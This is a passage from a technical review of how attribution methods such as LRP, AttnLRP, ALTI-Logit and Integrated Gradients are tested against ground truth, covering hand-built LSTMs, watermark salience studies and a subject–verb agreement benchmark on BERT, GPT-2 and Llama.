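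The objection is much stronger for real images, where other researchers now use the two measures. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies rank accuracy to regions experts marked and defines explanation quality as agreement with those regions. *Extremal Contours* (2025) more cautiously reports both measures under "locality" and treats faithfulness to the model separately. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. An outline of the bird cannot serve as ground truth in that case, because the classifier may rely on the trees.

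A similar problem arises when a document states a fact twice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 157 facts in long documents, and 59 of those facts also appear outside the marked region. A model can still answer correctly from the copy when the marked region is covered.

### Networks with hand-set weights

One way to avoid the objection is to build the network by hand, so that what it uses is known. Hao (2020) did this for four small LSTMs in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* and tested occlusion, Gradient, Gradient×Input, IG and LRP with signal-take-all. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but each method failed on at least some of them.

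In one task, the network has to detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two networks to do this, one that counts letters and one that moves between a fixed set of states. In "aacb", Hao expected both a's and the b to be relevant, but LRP highlighted only the b for both networks. Hao then deleted letters in order of relevance until no such pair was left. The best possible order required deleting 42.7% of the string on average, and random deletion 96.1%. LRP's order required 64.3% for the counting network but 96.0% for the other, no better than chance. IG's order required 47.5% and 94.9%.

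LRP also failed on one network, which checks whether a string has more a's than b's by adding to a counter for each "a" and subtracting for each "b". In "aabbb", the counter is back at zero after four letters. A memory of zero contributes nothing, so LRP gives the first four letters no relevance and the last "b" all of it. These scores satisfy conservation, but the explanation is wrong. The problem faded when Hao set the gates further from fully open, so it is probably rarer in trained networks. LRP was the only method to give reasonable results on the fourth network, which matches brackets.

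Even when a network's workings are fully known, the correct relevance scores depend on how relevance is defined. In the counting network, occlusion gave both a's in "aacb" a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the other to form the pair. Those scores are correct if relevance means that removing the letter would change the output, but wrong if it means that the letter is part of the evidence.

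Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, turned Hao's approach into a general principle. They argue that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only when paired with a handcrafted model, because different models can fit the same data in different ways. CLEVR-XAI does not meet this standard because its network is trained.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 networks by hand that each detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule. They gave each network two alternative final steps, and both versions classified millions of molecules without error. IG ranked the right atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 groups with one final step, but for only one group with the other. They did not test LRP, but the result suggests that any ranking of explanation methods based on a single network, such as the one in CLEVR-XAI, may not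 hold for other networks.

Handcrafted networks are very different from the models people want to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a compromise that Bastings and colleagues developed for text. They plant a telltale word in the training data, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks that word near the top.

### Relevance and eye-catching details

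Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, they added a watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, they added it to half of each, and in the third to none. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for telling cats from dogs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue.

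The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. In all three cases, the watermarked area got about twice the average relevance. For the ε version of LRP, the presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 67% of the variation in that area's relevance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training or merely common explained 3%. Four other methods, including a second version of LRP, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues conclude that relevance mostly follows whatever stands out in a picture.

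Some relevance on the watermark was justified even in networks that had never seen one, because their score dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the photos had watermarks. The researchers also ignored the sign of the relevance and tested only one type of network with default settings. None of this explains why the heatmaps for the first two versions were so alike. The horse classifier's reliance on its watermark is still well established, because heatmaps are not the only evidence for it.

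Clark and colleagues add that benchmarks may overstate how well explanation methods work if the ground truth stands out visually. The objects in CLEVR-XAI stand out from the grey surface, which could explain LRP's mass accuracy of 0.96 with the mask that covers all objects. It cannot explain the 0.85 on the target object, because a method that highlighted all objects equally, whatever the question, would score only about 0.16, the target's share of the object pixels.

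Researchers lose this safeguard when they reuse the images without the questions. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) trains a classifier to tell whether most objects in a CLEVR-XAI scene are metal or rubber and scores the heatmaps with the all-objects mask. A method that only highlights objects would do well on that test.

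## Explaining transformer language models

Arras's most recent paper extends the question of gates and signals to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector. Its *attention blocks* pass information between tokens. To update one token's vector, a block multiplies a vector from each available token by an attention weight and adds up the results. The weight acts much like a gate in an LSTM, so an explanation again has to divide relevance between the weight and the vector it multiplies.

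Three methods for explaining transformer language models, ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP, had each performed best in an earlier comparison. But nobody had tested ALTI-Logit against the other two until Arras and four colleagues did so in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, which they posted in February 2025.

### Three ways to divide a logit

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its *logit*, which it computes from the vector at the last position. Each attention block adds to this vector, and so does each *feed-forward block*, which processes each position separately. The logit is therefore a sum of contributions from the blocks, and the three methods differ in how they trace those contributions back to the words.

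ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the contribution of each attention block among the tokens that fed into it, then multiplies these shares across layers to trace them back to the input words. It treats attention weights as constants, so a word gets credit for the information it supplied but not for its effect on the weights. It doesn't divide the contributions of feed-forward blocks among the words. If a logit of 5 consists of 3.5 from attention blocks and 1.5 from feed-forward blocks, ALTI-Logit divides only the 3.5. The justification is that a feed-forward block doesn't mix information from different positions, but the vector that enters the block already contains information from many words, and the 1.5 may depend on any of them.

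Ameen Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers in 2022. Their version also treats attention weights as constants, which is the same as signal-take-all. Unlike ALTI-Logit, the version of LRP in the 2025 comparison passes relevance back through the feed-forward blocks, so all 5 units reach the words, except for what the bias terms absorb.

AttnLRP (2024), by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, uses the equal split. Half the relevance of each product goes to the attention weight, and from there to the tokens that determined it. A word can therefore get relevance even if it affected only the attention weights, much as the moneybag affected only a gate. Lapuschkin and Samek co-authored both AttnLRP and the 2025 comparison that includes it.

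With the equal split, AttnLRP does not conserve relevance at the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1. This is because part of softmax's output doesn't come from its input. For example, if four tokens all have a score of zero, softmax still gives each a weight of 0.25. Arras and colleagues compare the missing relevance to what a bias term absorbs.

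### A faster way to compute AttnLRP

LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, originally calculated the relevances explicitly at every layer. Arras and colleagues showed that a modified form of Gradient×Input gives the same relevances. This is faster because standard software already computes gradients efficiently.

In a linear layer, Gradient×Input needs no modification because it already gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule. For a product of two values, however, its scores add up to twice the output. For example, if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the output is 2. The output's rate of change is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the signal, so Gradient×Input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the gate and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the signal, for a total of 4.

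The solution is to treat half the product as a constant. The output is still 1 + 1 = 2, but only one half now responds to changes in the gate or the signal. This halves both rates of change, so each factor gets 1 and the total is 2.

The general proof is short. Write the product z = a · b as

z = ½ab + [½ab]

where the brackets mark the part that the software treats as constant. The rate of change of z with respect to a is then ½b. Let g be the rate of change of the logit with respect to z, so that z has a relevance of R = g · z. The relevance of a is

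a · ½b · g = ½ · z · g = ½R

and the same holds for b. This is the equal split.

Similar changes work for other layers. For example, if an activation function, the nonlinear function applied to a neuron's output, turns an input of 2 into 1.76, the software treats the ratio of output to input, 0.88, as a constant. The function then becomes a simple multiplication, and relevance passes through it unchanged. Transformers also divide their vectors by a standard deviation to keep the values in a stable range, and the software treats this standard deviation as constant. It leaves softmax unchanged because AttnLRP's rule for softmax is already Gradient×Input. To get LRP instead of AttnLRP, the software treats the whole attention weight as constant.

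This approach has another advantage. It never divides by a neuron's summed inputs, so it doesn't need the stabilising number ε.

Oliver Eberle and colleagues had already computed LRP in this way in 2023. The 2025 paper extended the approach to AttnLRP and proved that it works for each type of layer. On the first 1,000 sentences of their benchmark, Arras and colleagues found that the approach was a median of 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT's original code for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the graphics processor.

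### A test with verbs and their subjects

The benchmark uses the same task as Hao's study of grammar. The methods again explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, and the ground truth is the verb's subject.

The sentences come from Wikipedia. Tal Linzen and colleagues collected them, and Yoav Goldberg adapted the collection in 2019. According to the paper, each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "table" in "The keys on the table are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get such sentences wrong. The team scored only explanations of correct answers, so the model fairly likely used the subject, though other words can also indicate the number.

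The team discarded 46 of the 29,985 original sentences because both verb forms were identical, 1,005 because an automatic parser found no ordinary subject, and 148 because it did not recognise the verb as present tense. They also removed sentences that didn't suit a particular model, for example because its vocabulary splits the verb into several tokens. This left 28,472 sentences for BERT, 28,602 for GPT-2 and 28,629 for Llama 3. The team tested two sizes of each model, from 110 million to 3 billion parameters, and the models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of sentences.

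One of the four measures is *mean reciprocal rank*. For each sentence, it ranks all tokens by relevance and takes 1 divided by the rank of the subject's highest-ranked token, then averages the results across sentences. If the ranks in three sentences are 1, 2 and 4, the mean is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58. The table shows the results, with the best method for each model in bold.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
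|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | **0.808** | **0.852** | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | **0.580** | 0.634 | 0.658 | **0.814** | **0.764** |
| Gradient | **0.718** | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

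ALTI-Logit has no scores for BERT because BERT normalises its vectors at a different point, and adapting the method would have required a substantial redesign. The team did extend ALTI-Logit to Llama.

Scores for different model families are not directly comparable. The researchers suggest that BERT's are lower because its tokenizer produces longer inputs. A more important reason is probably that BERT gets the whole sentence, which averages 30 tokens, while GPT-2 and Llama get only the text before the verb, which averages 11. This makes the subject much harder to find by chance in BERT's input.

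The ranking of the methods varied between model families. AttnLRP was clearly the best method for both Llama models but came third for both GPT-2 models. ALTI-Logit led on GPT-2, although LRP had a slightly higher relevance mass accuracy there (0.367 against 0.342 on GPT2-small). Plain Gradient narrowly beat AttnLRP on BERT-base but was no better than random scores on Llama-3.2-3B. Arras and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand why the results differ so much between families whose components are mostly similar.

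The marker that Llama's software puts at the start of a text may explain some of ALTI-Logit's drop on Llama. In example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both the subject and this marker. Whenever the marker outranks the subject, the reciprocal rank is at most 0.5. GPT-2's inputs probably had no such marker, since the shortest had two tokens and Llama's shortest had three. The marker can't explain why AttnLRP did worse than LRP on GPT-2.

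### Errors in the test itself

Ferrando and colleagues had run a similar test in 2023, in which ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT2-small. They used the first subject in each sentence as the ground truth, even when it belonged to another verb. In "The guide says the keys on the table are missing", the label for "are" would be "guide" instead of "keys". With corrected labels, the score was 0.81, because ALTI-Logit's correct explanations were no longer counted as wrong.

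One of the four measures, *per-token accuracy*, also turned out to be unsuitable. It counts a token as correct if the token is part of the subject and has positive relevance, or is outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance. Gradient×Input scored best on every model, although its scores were mostly close to the 0.5 that random scores get. The three decomposition methods all scored below 0.5. The measure penalises a tiny positive relevance outside the subject as heavily as a large one, and other words can legitimately support the right verb form. Gradient scored only 0.04 on BERT because its relevance scores are never negative, so it gets nearly every token outside the subject wrong.

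The paper acknowledges that the parser makes mistakes and that the sentences contain misspellings and grammatical errors. Its authors believe these errors don't noticeably affect the comparison between methods. That is plausible for random errors, but systematic ones could favour one method. In all five of the paper's example heatmaps, the marked subject comes directly before the verb, although there should be another noun in between. Relative clauses are one possible reason. In "the keys on the table that are missing", a parser may mark "that" as the subject of "are". A method that simply favoured the last word would do well on such sentences.

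### Use in other software

The LXT library's download page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, now recommends the faster computation for most users and credits it to Arras and colleagues. LXT's *Quickstart* describes this computation as identical to the original AttnLRP but more efficient.

According to the download page, AttnLRP also "outperforms gradient-, decomposition- and perturbation-based methods". This fits the Llama results but not the GPT-2 results. On both GPT-2 models, ALTI-Logit and LRP beat AttnLRP on every measure except the unsuitable one, where the order was mixed. The LXT guidance for GPT-2 is to explain the difference between two logits, but the benchmark already did that.

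The paper still appears to be a preprint, as BIFOLD's entry for it lists no journal or conference. The abstract describes the dataset and code as publicly available, but according to a footnote, the link will follow once the paper is accepted. The team does not appear to have publicly released LRPx, its own toolbox, but others can use the method through LXT.

Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, a 2026 toolkit for investigating why language models make mistakes, is built on LXT and cites the 2025 paper for the faster computation. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to failures in instruction following, mathematics, coding and AI agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would have led the model back to a correct response, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. Only 17%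 to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a suitable pair of tokens.

In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma anyway. The heatmap showed that the instruction had not counted against the comma in this model, though it did in a larger model with 4 billion parameters. Heatmaps of the input revealed a likely cause for most of the failures studied outside mathematics, but many failures in mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers.

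These judgements are partly subjective. Two annotators initially agreed on how to classify only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After aligning their criteria, they agreed on 88% of coding cases.

Tan and colleagues also compared methods on 60 failures by masking the tokens each method identified as most relevant until the model no longer preferred the wrong answer. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with LRP and 3.7 with Gradient. The model did not necessarily give the right answer afterwards. The small gap between AttnLRP and LRP suggests that the choice between them matters less here than in the verb test.

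### Clues to the changing order

Newer studies have found weaknesses in AttnLRP, but none explains why its rank depends on the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result of the equal split depends on how a network groups its multiplications. For example, if one network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the last factor gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If another computes it as 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. The two networks always give the same output, so a difference between their explanations cannot reflect what they compute.

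For a BERT model, You and colleagues also compared each word's relevance score with the effect of removing that word from the input. On film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping AttnLRP's softmax step helped most in the middle and later layers, and the researchers concluded that this step is a major source of error.

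This would fit LRP's lead over AttnLRP on GPT-2. But BERT was the only language model they tested, and AttnLRP beat LRP on BERT in the verb test. So even for a single type of model, the better method depends on the task and on how researchers measure success.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with how LRP handles word order. Some transformers encode word order by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the input, while Llama rotates vectors inside its attention blocks. Existing versions of LRP assign no separate relevance to positions, and Bakish and colleagues prove that this breaks conservation when position vectors are added at the input. GPT-2 and BERT both add them there, but AttnLRP did poorly on GPT-2 and comparatively well on BERT, so broken conservation alone does not seem to explain the poor results.

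*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) included AttnLRP in a comparison on both GPT-2 and Llama, but scored internal components such as attention heads instead of input words. Repeating You and colleagues' layer-by-layer experiment on GPT-2 and Llama, using the verb test, would address the puzzle more directly by showing whether the softmax step does more damage in GPT-2.
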